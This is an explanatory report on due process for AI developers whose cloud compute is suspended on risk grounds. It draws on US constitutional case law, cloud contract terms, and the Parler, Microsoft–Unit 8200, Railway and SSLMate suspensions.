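# Due process for AI developers denied cloud computing on risk grounds

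## How AI developers lose access to computing power, and what due process asks

AI developers need large amounts of compute, the processing power used to train models and run them for users. Most rent it over the internet from a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which operates the data centers. The provider can cut off a customer at any time, and sometimes does so because it or a government considers the customer a risk. Either may worry that the customer is a front for a sanctioned company or a foreign military, is building something dangerous, or simply will not pay.

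Due process means fair procedure before or after a harmful decision, above all notice, reasons and a chance to respond. In US constitutional law, it binds only the government. This limit causes much of the difficulty for AI developers, because a private company is usually the one that cuts off their computing power.

### Why developers rent, and what a cut-off stops

AI developers rent computing power mainly because of cost. Advanced models run in data centers that house tens of thousands of specialized chips, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes the reliance on cloud providers to the upfront cost of these data centers and to economies of scale. Training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, faster than chips became cheaper, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and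 Heim, 2023). Some leading AI firms run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with a provider, while smaller developers mostly have ordinary customer accounts.

Egan and Heim see an advantage for governments in cloud computing. Nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, but a cloud provider can restrict or end a customer's access at any stage, which also leaves the customer vulnerable.

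A training run, the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers, or weights, can occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks. If access ends midway, the run stops and the developer has to resume from the last saved copy, or checkpoint. Developers often store checkpoints with the same provider, alongside their training data and finished weights, which for practical purposes are the model. A block on the whole account cuts off access to all of this, so the developer cannot simply move the run to another provider. If the developer's product runs on the same account, its customers lose service too, even though they are not suspected of anything.

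The harm to the developer depends partly on whether the provider suspends or terminates the account. A suspension, which the provider can lift, blocks access but leaves the contract in force. Termination ends the contract and may end the provider's duty to keep the developer's data.

### Three routes to a denial

Sometimes a provider cuts off a customer on its own judgment, because it finds a breach of its terms of service or decides that the customer is bad for business. Amazon cut off the social network Parler this way, under their contract, in January 2021. The Carnegie Endowment's 2022 policy brief *Cloud Access Restrictions and Content Moderation* found no public consensus on when providers should restrict access and little public insight into how they decide. The brief is mainly about online speech, but a provider uses the same power when it suspends an AI developer.

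A government can also target the customer through a designation, a formal decision that identifies a person or company as a risk and attaches legal restrictions to the name. The two most relevant American lists are the Entity List and the SDN List. The Commerce Department's Entity List names parties to whom exports of controlled goods and technology need a license. The SDN List, kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), names parties whose property is blocked and with whom Americans may generally not deal. The effects differ. In 2023, Egan and Heim noted that export controls did not yet stop a company from using restricted chips through the cloud. American developers can also face designations, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the Pentagon that reached two courts.

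In the remaining route, a government describes the customers or uses that providers must refuse, without naming anyone, and each provider works out which of its customers fit the description. An export rule of this type, based on what an item is for or who will use it, is called an end-use control. Heim and colleagues compare providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and deny boarding for specified violations. Proposals for screening compute would extend this role. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for instance, proposes that providers deny unverified users compute above a set threshold.

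Such rules blur responsibility. If a customer complains, the provider may say that the law required the refusal, while the agency may say that it never made a decision about that customer. The rules can also lead to over-compliance, where providers refuse more customers than the law requires. A provider that expects a penalty for accepting the wrong customer, but none for refusing the right one, has a reason to refuse in doubtful cases. The banking history that Egan and Heim recount suggests that firms respond to penalties. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

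### Know-your-customer checks and the usual flags

Suspicion often starts with a know-your-customer check, in which a business verifies a client's identity before providing a service. The practice comes from banking, where US law requires financial institutions to identify customers, find out who ultimately owns them, examine riskier ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Cloud providers had no general duty to verify identity before selling advanced AI compute when Egan and Heim proposed one. Their proposal applied only to customers above a threshold set near the largest models of the time, and would have covered only a handful of projects.

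Their list of possible requirements gives a good idea of what raises a flag:

- Identity: the company's papers do not match government registries, or its name appears on an official list.
- Ownership: the source of its money is unclear, or a beneficial owner (someone who controls the company or holds at least 25 percent of it) has ties to a country of concern.
- Location: directors, internet addresses or large flows of data point to such a country.
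- Suspected misuse: the pattern of computing does not fit the stated purpose, or the customer asks for far more compute than leading models need.

Suspected payment fraud is another, more everyday reason for losing access. A provider may suspect that a card is stolen or that one customer is behind several accounts. Using several accounts can also be a sign of "structuring", which means splitting a large project into pieces that each stay below a reporting threshold.

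Most of these flags concern the customer's identity and location. Providers have less evidence about what the customer is doing. A provider knows how many chip-hours a customer has used and how the chips connect to one another, and Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop ways to recognize a large training run from this information. But without direct access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot verify what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A judgment of risk therefore usually relies on indirect signs, which some harmless companies will also show.

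Egan and Heim also suggest that providers share information to catch customers who evade checks by moving between them, though US antitrust law may restrict this. Sharing could also spread a mistaken flag to every provider a developer might turn to, unless providers also shared corrections.

### Whom the Constitution binds

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth puts the same limit on the states. Under the state-action doctrine, neither amendment applies to private firms, with narrow exceptions.

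The nearest precedent to a cloud suspension is *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a case about electricity that Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint in *American Constitutionalism*. In October 1971 a private utility in York, Pennsylvania, cut off Catherine Jackson's power, claiming that she had not paid and had tampered with her meter. She sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled her to adequate notice, a hearing and an opportunity to pay. The Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. The majority held that neither extensive regulation nor its monopoly made the company an arm of the state. Justice Marshall, in dissent, saw no reason to protect a private firm's freedom of choice when it was "the only electric company in town". Even his argument would be hard for a cloud customer to use, since the customer can usually try another provider.

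The Court confirmed the doctrine in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). The city had chosen a nonprofit to run Manhattan's public-access television channels under close state regulation. The nonprofit suspended two producers who had made a film critical of it, and they sued under the First Amendment. The Court held, five to four, that the nonprofit was a private actor, but noted that it might still be liable under state law or for breach of contract. A developer suspended by a private cloud provider is in much the same position as the producers.

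*Jackson* may still allow a due process claim when the government orders the refusal. The majority stressed that the state commission had allowed the utility's shut-off practice but had never ordered it. A developer could argue that a rule compelling providers to refuse certain customers is such an order. The argument seems strongest when the rule leaves the provider nothing to decide, and weaker the more the provider uses its own judgment about who the customer is.

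Foreign developers may have no constitutional claim even against the government itself. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held in 1999 that a foreign entity with neither property nor presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. Limited connections can be enough, however. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the same court considered an Iranian opposition group that had an office in Washington's National Press Building and claimed an interest in a small bank account. The court, which also reviewed classified material, found the group's connections substantial enough. A year later, in *32 County Sovereignty Committee v. Department of State*, it ruled against Irish groups that could show only post office boxes rented personally by some American members and a bank account those members used to send money to Ireland. In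 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached the same result in a sanctions case, against a Belgian citizen with no US connections.

None of these cases involved a cloud customer. A foreign developer with prepaid credit, or with model weights on a server in Virginia, could argue that it has property in the United States. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

### The Mathews test

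Where due process applies, US courts use a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure it requires. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability had ended, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He disputed the finding by letter, but the agency upheld it and his payments stopped. He could still get a full hearing, and back payments if he won, but only afterwards. He argued that he was entitled to the hearing before his payments stopped.

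The Court disagreed, after weighing three factors:

- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that more procedure would require.

The Court conceded that a wrongful loss of benefits could last more than a year, but thought disabled workers like Eldridge were less exposed than welfare recipients, who may have nothing to live on while they wait. The risk of error seemed modest to the Court because the decision turned mostly on doctors' reports, which a claimant can answer in writing. Hearings on demand would also be expensive. Justice Brennan's dissent noted harm that back payments do not repair. While the benefits were cut off, Eldridge's family had reportedly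 lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and was sleeping in one bed.

The opinion also shows why an overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is by itself weak evidence of the share of all decisions that were wrong. The parties' reversal rates for the same system ranged from 3.3 percent to 58.6 percent. The high figure covered only people who had lost on reconsideration and appealed again. The low figure was a share of all denials and left out mistakes that the agency had already corrected on reconsideration; including them raised it to 12.2 percent.

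In the Iranian case, the D.C. Circuit treated what procedure is due and when it is due as separate questions, which the government had conflated. The need to protect classified evidence could justify withholding some of the government's case from the group, but it did not explain why the State Department could not warn the group before designating it. The court required advance notice unless the Secretary of State could show a particular need to delay notice until after the designation.

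### A start-up in the middle of a training run

In a hypothetical case, a start-up of ten people rents 256 chips for a 30-day training run. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, this costs $15,360 a day. On day 18, with about $276,000 spent, an automated check flags the account because a founder has logged in from abroad, a new investor holds its shares through a fund with unclear ownership, and compute use has jumped. The provider suspends the account. The training checkpoints are in the provider's storage, and the start-up's trial product, which a few paying customers use, also goes down.

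A court could apply the Mathews test directly if a government agency had made this decision. No court would apply it to a provider acting alone, but its factors are still a sensible guide to what the provider should do.

The start-up's interest is large, and if the flag proves mistaken, it will receive nothing comparable to Eldridge's back payments. By then, its customers may have left and its chips may have gone to someone else. It could easily run out of money in the ten or eleven months that claimants like Eldridge at the time waited between asking for a hearing and getting a decision.

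The risk of error looks high. The founder was visiting family, and compute use jumped because the run had started. It is fair to ask who owns the fund, but a share register would probably answer that. None of the signs has much to do with the model's purpose. Telling the start-up what triggered the flag would burden the provider very little and might resolve the matter in a day. An oral hearing would add less because documents can mostly settle the dispute, as the Supreme Court reasoned about medical reports.

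The account may, however, really be a front. Every further day of training would then give its owners a better model, and a warning would give them time to copy the weights elsewhere. Reviews take staff time, and many flagged accounts will turn out to be fraudulent. These concerns are more about timing than about whether the start-up should get reasons. The provider could block downloads and new jobs, let the current run continue or at least save a checkpoint, and send its reasons the same day. Someone who was not involved in flagging the account could then decide the case within, say, three working days. On these facts, that seems a better balance than suspending the account without explanation. But if the start-up were a confirmed match with the SDN List, the provider could not lawfully keep serving it, and the start-up would have to take its case to OFAC.

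### Seven measures

The same questions fit a suspension by a private cloud, a designation and a refusal under a general rule.

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Notice | Did anyone tell the customer, and was it before or after the decision took effect? |
| Reasons | Did the customer get a written explanation specific enough to answer? |
| Chance to answer | Could the customer put evidence before someone with the power to change the decision? |
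| Independent reviewer | Did someone other than the original decision-maker look at the case again? |
| Time limit | Did the reviewer have a deadline, and how long did correction actually take? |
| Remedy | What did a successful customer get back: access, data, money? |
| Published record | Can outsiders see how many denials, appeals and reversals there were? |

The first four resemble what the Supreme Court required before a welfare cut-off in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which also included a right to bring a lawyer and to confront witnesses. The time limit and the remedy reflect the weight that *Mathews* gave to how long a wrongful loss lasts and to back payments. The published record comes instead from calls for transparency such as the Carnegie Endowment's, which also asked providers for a clear process for customers to challenge content removals.

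Fairness concerns how the decision-maker treats the customer, whatever the outcome. Correctability is a separate matter of whether a wrong decision is reversed, how soon, and how much of the damage is undone. A provider that gives no reasons but restores an account two hours after a phone call is unfair, though its mistakes are reasonably easy to correct. An agency that follows careful written procedures but takes two years to decide a petition may be fair but slow to correct its mistakes. The Iranian group won its due process argument in 2001, but the court left the designation in force while the State Department reconsidered.

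Providers can also err by admitting a dangerous customer. Egan and Heim worry about foreign militaries that get around export controls, and about future models that help people design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A provider can end such a customer's access later, but it cannot retrieve a model that the customer has already trained and copied elsewhere. Nobody appeals against being admitted, so appeals figures don't include these mistakes. A provider that checked no one would have no wrongful refusals, however many dangerous customers it admitted.

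## Parler and Amazon: what cloud contracts allow

Amazon Web Services (AWS) suspended Parler, a social network, in January 2021, and Parler sued to get its servers back. Parler was not an AI developer, but it had accepted the same kind of standard contract that AI developers accept when they open a cloud account. The Constitution does not bind Amazon, so the dispute depended mostly on that contract.

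### How Amazon suspended Parler

Parler started in 2018, called itself a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to remove as few posts as possible. It had rented servers from Amazon since June of that year, and by early 2021 it claimed 15 million accounts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the two companies disagreed about their dealings before Amazon suspended Parler. Amazon said it had repeatedly complained about posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had responded late or inadequately. Parler said Amazon's messages had led Parler's officers to believe Amazon wanted more of their business.

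On January 6, supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later and, by Parler's account, large numbers of new users joined its platform. Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence".

On January 9 Amazon emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. It said Parler had no effective process for complying with Amazon's terms and, after the riot, posed "a very real risk to public safety". Amazon cut off the service as scheduled. In court filings it called the suspension a "last resort", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*.

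Parler therefore had advance notice and reasons specific enough to answer, which is more than its contract required. But it had less than two days to respond, and only Amazon employees could accept its answer.

### Why the judge refused to restore service

Parler sued on January 11 and asked for an order restoring its service while the case went on. Judge Barbara Rothstein had briefs from both sides by January 13 and held a hearing by video the next day. She refused the order on January 21, ten days after Parler sued, which is fast for a court. Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* that by then Parler had only a bare-bones web presence, through a Russian-owned service.

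To get a preliminary injunction, a claimant must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of fairness favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Federal courts in the western states accept a somewhat weaker case on the merits if the claimant would suffer much more without the order than the other side would with it. Parler did not satisfy the judge on any of these points.

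Parler's contract claim depended on two clauses. The first let either side end the contract if the other was in "material breach" and had not fixed the breach within 30 days of receiving notice. Parler said Amazon owed it those 30 days. The second let Amazon terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had a right to suspend, and any breach by the customer gave it that right. The contract made Parler responsible for its users' posts, and Parler did not deny that some of those posts broke Amazon's rules. Amazon insisted that it had only suspended the account and had not terminated the contract. The judge thought the difference did not matter at this stage, since the same facts allowed Amazon to do either.

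On this reading, the 30-day period gave customers almost no protection, because any breach serious enough to trigger it also allowed Amazon to ignore it.

Parler alleged in its antitrust claim that Amazon had acted to help Twitter. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but Parler had no evidence of an agreement, and an Amazon executive swore that, as far as the executive knew, the two companies had never discussed Parler. Parler also complained that Amazon had not acted against Twitter, where users posted similar content. Amazon did not host Twitter's feed, though it had signed a deal in December 2020 to start doing so. Parler's remaining claim was that Amazon had interfered with its business relationships. This claim required an improper purpose or improper means, and the judge saw only "the scantest speculation" of either.

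To show irreparable harm, Parler said that it faced "extinction". The judge accepted that its injuries might be irreparable but made no finding, and she noted Parler's admission that damages could compensate much of the harm. She did not discuss the clause in which AWS (2020) disclaimed any compensation for a customer's inability to use the service after a suspension or termination. That clause is in the June 2020 terms, which match the clauses she quoted. A customer can therefore be denied an injunction because damages would be an adequate remedy, even though its contract rules out those damages.

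The judge was firmest on the public interest. She wrote that restoring Parler before it had a working moderation system would bring back the same violent content, and she refused to make Amazon host it. A developer suspended over an unclear shareholding would not face that objection, so the ruling on the contract clauses matters more to AI developers than the one on the public interest.

### The second lawsuit

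Parler's website and app returned in mid-February on servers run by SkySilk, a Los Angeles company, MyNorthwest reported. On March 2 Parler dropped its federal case and filed a new one in a Washington state court, according to Law Street Media (2021). It no longer asked for its servers back. It sought damages for breach of contract, unfair trade practices and defamation, and still maintained that Amazon had owed it 30 days' notice, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*.

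Amazon moved the case to federal court the next day. The two sides then argued for months over which court should hear it, until Judge Rothstein returned it to King County Superior Court. The Chronicle reported that her order was under seal to protect information about who owned Parler. Months after the suspension, no court had made a final decision on whether Amazon had broken the contract.

### What the standard terms promise now

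AWS (2026) and Google Cloud both have standard terms that give them broad powers to suspend customers, though Google promises somewhat more procedure. Google has revised its terms several times. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such changes, recorded one in September 2026 that hurts customers by letting Google terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's breach cannot be cured.

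| Clause | AWS, June 2026 | Google Cloud, earlier text with the September 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Security risk, possible harm to other customers' systems, possible legal liability, possible fraud, material breach, non-payment, insolvency | Uncorrected violation of the acceptable use policy, danger to the service or other customers, suspected intrusion, legal requirement, breach of listed restrictions, late payment |
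| Notice | At the moment of suspension | A request to correct a use-policy violation; no advance notice in urgent cases |
| Reasons | No promise | On request after an urgent suspension, unless the law forbids it |
| Time to cure | None before suspension; 30 days before termination if the customer can remedy the problem | 24 hours before suspension for use-policy violations; 30 days before termination unless Google finds the breach incurable |
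| Data after termination | 30 days to retrieve it, but no such promise if Amazon terminates for cause or at a government's request | Access ends unless the contract provides otherwise |
| Liability cap | Fees paid for the service over the previous 12 months | Much the same |
| Forum | Binding arbitration for US customers | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |

Amazon's current terms are better for customers than the ones Parler had. Amazon must now "reasonably determine" that a ground for suspension exists, not just determine it, and a breach must be material. It can no longer turn every suspension into an immediate termination. A customer that can fix the problem has 30 days from the suspension to do so. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026), the company's public log of contract changes, has no entry announcing this period, and several entries mention little more than making the agreement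 easier to read.

The new wording would probably not have kept Parler online. Amazon could still have suspended it that night, but would have had to leave the contract in place for 30 days or show that Parler could not remedy the breach. Those days would matter to an AI developer mainly because of its stored checkpoints and weights, but the terms do not guarantee access to stored data during a suspension, and they make the customer responsible for backups.

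Some grounds for suspension require very little evidence. Amazon can suspend a customer if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "could be fraudulent". Amazon could be wrong about fraud by the start-up whose founder logged in from abroad and still be within its rights, because the flags might make it reasonable to suspect fraud.

Two other clauses in the AWS agreement tie the contract to government action. In one, the customer promises that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is on a list of restricted parties, including the Entity List and the SDN List. Amazon could therefore treat an Entity List designation as a breach even where export law would still allow the service. The other lets Amazon terminate immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be orders, so Amazon may cut off a developer at the request of an official who has no legal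 power to require it.

Google's 24-hour rule gives customers the clearest chance in either contract to fix a violation, but it has a large exception. Google Cloud may suspend a customer immediately for breaking any of a list of restrictions, one of which prohibits using the service in violation of the acceptable use policy. Read literally, the exception covers every case to which the 24-hour rule applies. A court might read it more narrowly, since otherwise the rule would have no effect. The list also covers unapproved cryptocurrency mining, breaches of export controls and using several accounts to avoid fees. ConductAtlas reports that Google extended these restrictions to customers' use of AI agents in October 2026. Its automated summary of the new text indicates that the 24-hour rule remains.

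Microsoft has used looser language. Under an older Cloud Agreement, it could suspend an online service while a customer was violating its acceptable use policy, and it promised advance notice only "when reasonable". In a copy of its Customer Agreement on a British government site, Microsoft promises 30 days' notice before auditing a customer's compliance.

Even the rules for giving notice favor Amazon. Its emails take effect when sent, whether or not the customer receives them, and it can give some notices just by posting them on its website. The customer must give notice by fax, courier, registered or certified mail, or personal delivery. Google lets both sides give notice by email.

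### Damages and secrecy

The liability caps depend on what the customer has already paid, and Amazon normally bills monthly. A start-up that loses its account on day 18 of its first month may have incurred $276,000 in charges without having paid any, so its cap could be close to zero. Amazon may choose not to bill for charges after the suspension, but the start-up still owes for the 18 days of a run it cannot finish.

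A long-standing customer has a higher cap but would still struggle to recover that much, because both companies exclude lost profits and revenue, which are usually the main loss when a product goes offline. Amazon also excludes the value of the customer's content, which would presumably include trained weights, and losses from the service being unavailable. Since September 2025, however, Amazon's limits have not protected it from liability to customers in the European Union for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

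The AWS arbitration clause lets an arbitrator grant an injunction as a court could, but the arbitrator must apply the same contract, and a court can review the decision only on limited grounds. US customers also give up class actions. In eight countries, including Brazil, India and Taiwan, Amazon and the customer agree to keep even the existence of an arbitration confidential. Outsiders know about Parler's case because a court published its reasons. Arbitration usually leaves no such record, so outsiders can't count how often customers win.

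Both contracts also restrict what a customer may say in public. Amazon's customers agree not to make any "public communication" about the agreement or their use of the service, and Google requires written consent for blog or social media posts on the same subjects, with a few exceptions. Read literally, these clauses would bar a suspended developer from complaining online. It is unclear whether a provider would enforce them or whether a court would allow it.

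### What large customers can negotiate

Standard terms apply to customers who click to accept them. Under Google Cloud's terms, a contract that Google and a customer sign offline replaces the online version completely, and an order form takes precedence over most of it. A large buyer can therefore ask for longer notice before suspension, a named person to call, a higher liability cap or read-only access to its data during a dispute. A small buyer cannot get these by adding them to a purchase order, because Amazon's agreement cancels any terms added that way.

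Companies mostly keep negotiated contracts confidential, so it is hard to know how many contain such protections. A customer's bargaining power comes from how much it spends, not how many users it has. Parler claimed millions of users, yet the clauses in its case came from Amazon's published agreement.

Large customers may also be able to fix their terms for several years, whereas the standard agreements allow the provider to change them. Google's material changes usually take effect 30 days after posting, while most of Amazon's take effect on posting. In both cases a customer accepts the changes by continuing to use the service, which a developer in the middle of a long training run can hardly avoid.

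### What a suspended customer can still claim

Breach of contract is the most natural claim. It is more likely to succeed under Amazon's current wording than it was in 2021, because a customer can now argue that the suspension was unreasonable. It is also more likely to succeed if the customer, unlike Parler, denies having breached the contract itself. Even if the provider's suspicion was mistaken, the customer must show that it was unreasonable, and must also show a loss that the liability clauses do not exclude.

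US courts also generally read a duty of good faith into contracts. They use it to control how a party exercises a right, but usually don't let it cancel a right the contract plainly grants. A provider that invented a reason to deny service, or refused to open documents it had requested, might breach this duty. The proof would be in the provider's internal messages, which a customer normally sees only after the parties exchange evidence. Judge Rothstein ruled on Parler's motion before that stage, as judges normally do with urgent requests.

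A customer can also sue under state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, as Parler did in its second suit. These laws vary considerably by state, and some mainly protect consumers. A provider will answer that it published its terms and followed them, so it deceived no one. The customer might reply that a term can be unfair even when everybody can read it. That argument seems stronger for a small developer who had no chance to negotiate, but any damages or settlement would come long after the training run had failed.

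An antitrust claim requires either an agreement between firms or a single firm with close to monopoly power. A provider that acts alone has made no agreement. Parler's own complaint put Amazon's share of the world cloud market at a third, and US courts generally look for well over half before finding monopoly power. The claim might be more plausible if several providers shared a blacklist and all refused the same developer, but the developer would still have to prove that they had agreed to refuse it.

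A developer bringing these claims must seek an injunction when it has the least evidence, because only an injunction could get it back online soon enough to save its business. Damages come later, if at all, and are limited by terms the provider wrote. Most customers would do better to persuade the provider to reconsider than to sue it.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft handled a much larger customer differently in 2025. On August 6 *The Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In May Microsoft had said that earlier reviews found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, Microsoft opened another review with the law firm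 Covington & Burling.

On September 25 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in a message the company also published that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He said the company acted because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content, out of respect for the customer's privacy.

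Microsoft acted more slowly and narrowly than Amazon did when it suspended Parler. It took about six weeks from opening the review to announcing a decision, and it disabled particular services while leaving others running, including the cybersecurity services it supplied to Israel. It also gave reasons that the customer and the public could dispute. The customer still had no independent appeal, since Microsoft had commissioned the inquiry and made the decision itself.

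*The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch data center within days of the first story, well before Microsoft acted. If Microsoft's aim was to stop the surveillance, the six weeks gave the unit time to continue it elsewhere. The customer also had advantages that a start-up lacks. It was a government ministry with a large account, and journalists had already made the case public. Microsoft had good reason to explain itself, and the episode is not evidence that it would take similar care over a ten-person company with a suspicious login.

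### The case for wide discretion

Providers have serious reasons for wanting broad powers to suspend customers. Someone using a stolen card or attacking other customers can do a great deal of damage in a day, and a required 30-day cure period before every suspension would give dishonest customers 30 days to continue. Customers also share the cloud's machines and networks, so suspending one can protect the others. In Parler's case, the judge accepted Amazon's argument that forced hosting would interfere with its ability to keep its services from promoting violence.

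Providers risk legal penalties for keeping the wrong customer, but a customer they wrongly suspend can claim very little under the standard contract. Both facts encourage providers to over-comply. This makes caution sensible for them and explains why standard terms let them act on the mere possibility of liability or fraud.

The other argument is that a business should be free to refuse to help with something it considers wrong, even if the activity is legal. Microsoft based its decision on its own terms and principles, without waiting for a court to declare the surveillance unlawful. A rule that let providers suspend only for proven illegality would have made that decision much harder. People who approve of one of these two suspensions and condemn the other need to explain why the provider's freedom should depend on the customer.

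These arguments support quick action and a wide choice of grounds, but they do less to justify silence afterwards. Microsoft explained a politically sensitive decision without opening its customer's files, and Google's terms promise reasons on request, so neither company can think that explanations are impossible. The best objection is that a detailed explanation shows a fraudster what to hide next time. That is a good reason to withhold the exact signal that raised the alarm, but not to withhold the general accusation from a customer whose identity the provider has already checked. An honest customer who isn't told the accusation doesn't know what evidence to send.

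## Railway and SSLMate: mistaken suspensions by Google Cloud

Google Cloud suspended the hosting company Railway on May 19, 2026, and restored its account within about twenty minutes. Railway calls the suspension a mistake. Google Cloud has also suspended SSLMate, a much smaller customer, three times, without ever saying more than that it had detected an unspecified breach of its terms. Google accused neither company of dangerous AI work, but AI developers rent from the same provider, which scans its customers for fraud and abuse. A developer it flagged by mistake would have to use the same appeal process.

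### How Railway lost and regained its account

Railway hosts software for other developers, who supply the code while Railway manages the servers. It has more than three million users, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). Railway kept some of its users' services on its own hardware and some on machines rented from Amazon and Google. Its control plane, the software behind its dashboard and its directory of where each service runs, ran on Google Cloud.

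According to Railway's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google suspended the company in an automated action that covered many accounts, without contacting individual customers beforehand. Railway's engineers had to work out the cause themselves. Angelo Saraceno of Railway told Sharwood that the company's resources at first seemed not to exist (*Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*, 2026).

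| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring raises an alarm |
| 22:19 | Engineers find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files a ticket of the highest urgency and contacts its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Account access returns, with all machines stopped and disks out of reach |
| 22:35 | Services on Amazon's and Railway's own machines start to become unreachable |
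| 23:54 | All disks are ready, but the network is still down |
| 01:30 | Machines begin to recover |
| 01:38 | Users' traffic flows again |
| 04:00 | Railway confirms that its dashboard and login work |
| 07:58 | Railway declares the incident resolved |

The reported times conflict. Khanduri and De Arkland date the suspension to 22:20, but the first alarm came at 22:10 and Railway's engineers had found the cause by 22:19. Saraceno put the first signs of trouble at around 22:00. If the suspension set off the alarm, Google must have acted by 22:10, and Railway had no access for at least 19 minutes. TechRadar's figure of nine minutes is measured from 22:20.

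Railway's staff also gave different accounts of how quickly Google helped. Saraceno complained that Google's support team took an hour to engage, while Khanduri and De Arkland say the account manager was involved at 22:22 and access was restored seven minutes later. Both accounts could be right if the account manager got the suspension lifted and the technical staff joined later to help with the disks and network.

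### Why the outage lasted for hours

Lifting the suspension restored Railway's access to its account but did not restart what the suspension had stopped. Disks, machines and networking each needed a separate recovery, but a machine needs the disk that holds its data, and users need a working network to reach the machine. At 01:34, the machines at Google had recovered but network problems on Google's side kept services from starting, according to the status updates copied in IsDown's *Railway Service Disruption* (2026). Khanduri and De Arkland were later more cautious about the cause, and were still waiting for Google to confirm whether the delay was its fault.

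Railway's services elsewhere also failed, though neither Amazon nor Railway had switched anything off. The machines that direct users' traffic look up each service in the directory at Google and keep a temporary copy of the entry. When the copies expired, the machines could no longer find services that were still running. Railway took full responsibility for this weakness in its design. During the restart, Railway had to hold back the jobs that had queued up, and GitHub, the code-hosting site some users log in through, began limiting Railway's many repeated requests.

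Railway's users could not retrieve backups of their databases while the dashboard was down, as InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* points out. One user made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

Google reversed its decision seven minutes after Railway filed its ticket, but Railway needed another nine and a half hours to recover fully. The appeal process was excellent if judged only by the time to reinstatement. A large training run might be at least as hard to restart as Railway's service, because its chips, storage and the fast network between them must all work at once.

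### What set off the suspension

InfoQ found no public explanation from Google, and The Stack (2026) asked for one but got no response. The closest thing to an explanation is an unattributed claim in TechRadar's report that Google had identified a surge in abuse across many accounts, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. This contradicts Railway's statement that Google contacted nobody in advance. Perhaps the warnings went to other customers, or to an address that nobody at Railway was reading.

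Railway hosts its users' code, so one of them could have been mining cryptocurrency without Railway's knowledge. That would explain the flag, but nobody has confirmed it. Railway says Google acted "incorrectly", but it had an incentive to blame its supplier. Google's quick reversal supports Railway's account, though a provider might also rush to restore a large customer that had broken a rule.

Railway's customers were dissatisfied as well. *Railway Needs a Real RCA, Not a Policy Reminder* (RCA stands for root-cause analysis) asks whether the trigger was billing, abuse or something else. In *Incident Report* (0xedb, 2026), a discussion on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, one participant argued that Google could not discuss a customer's account in public and that the answer had to come from Railway. That is a fair point about public statements, but it would not excuse withholding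 the reason from Railway. Google has explained a serious error before. After it deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in 2024, it blamed a setting its own operators had left blank, according to The Stack.

### SSLMate's three suspensions

SSLMate helps customers manage the certificates that secure websites. It used Google Cloud almost entirely to connect to its customers' own Google accounts, through a method Google's documentation suggested. Andrew Ayer, who runs the company, describes the suspensions in *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025).

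In 2024 those connections began to fail. Google had sent no email, and Ayer did not notice right away because only his customers saw the errors. When he tried to log in, he saw a notice that his account was disabled. Google's support staff replied faster than he expected, but they wanted him to write from the email address attached to the account. Google had disabled that address too, so his message bounced, and at first the staff would not deal with him from another one. They also asked for the IDs of his projects, the units into which Google divides a customer's resources, but he could look these up only in the online console, which he could not open.

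He regained access after several emails and a phone verification, though two projects remained suspended. The next day, Google notified him by automated email that it had restricted his access again. It took another 19 hours to get everything working.

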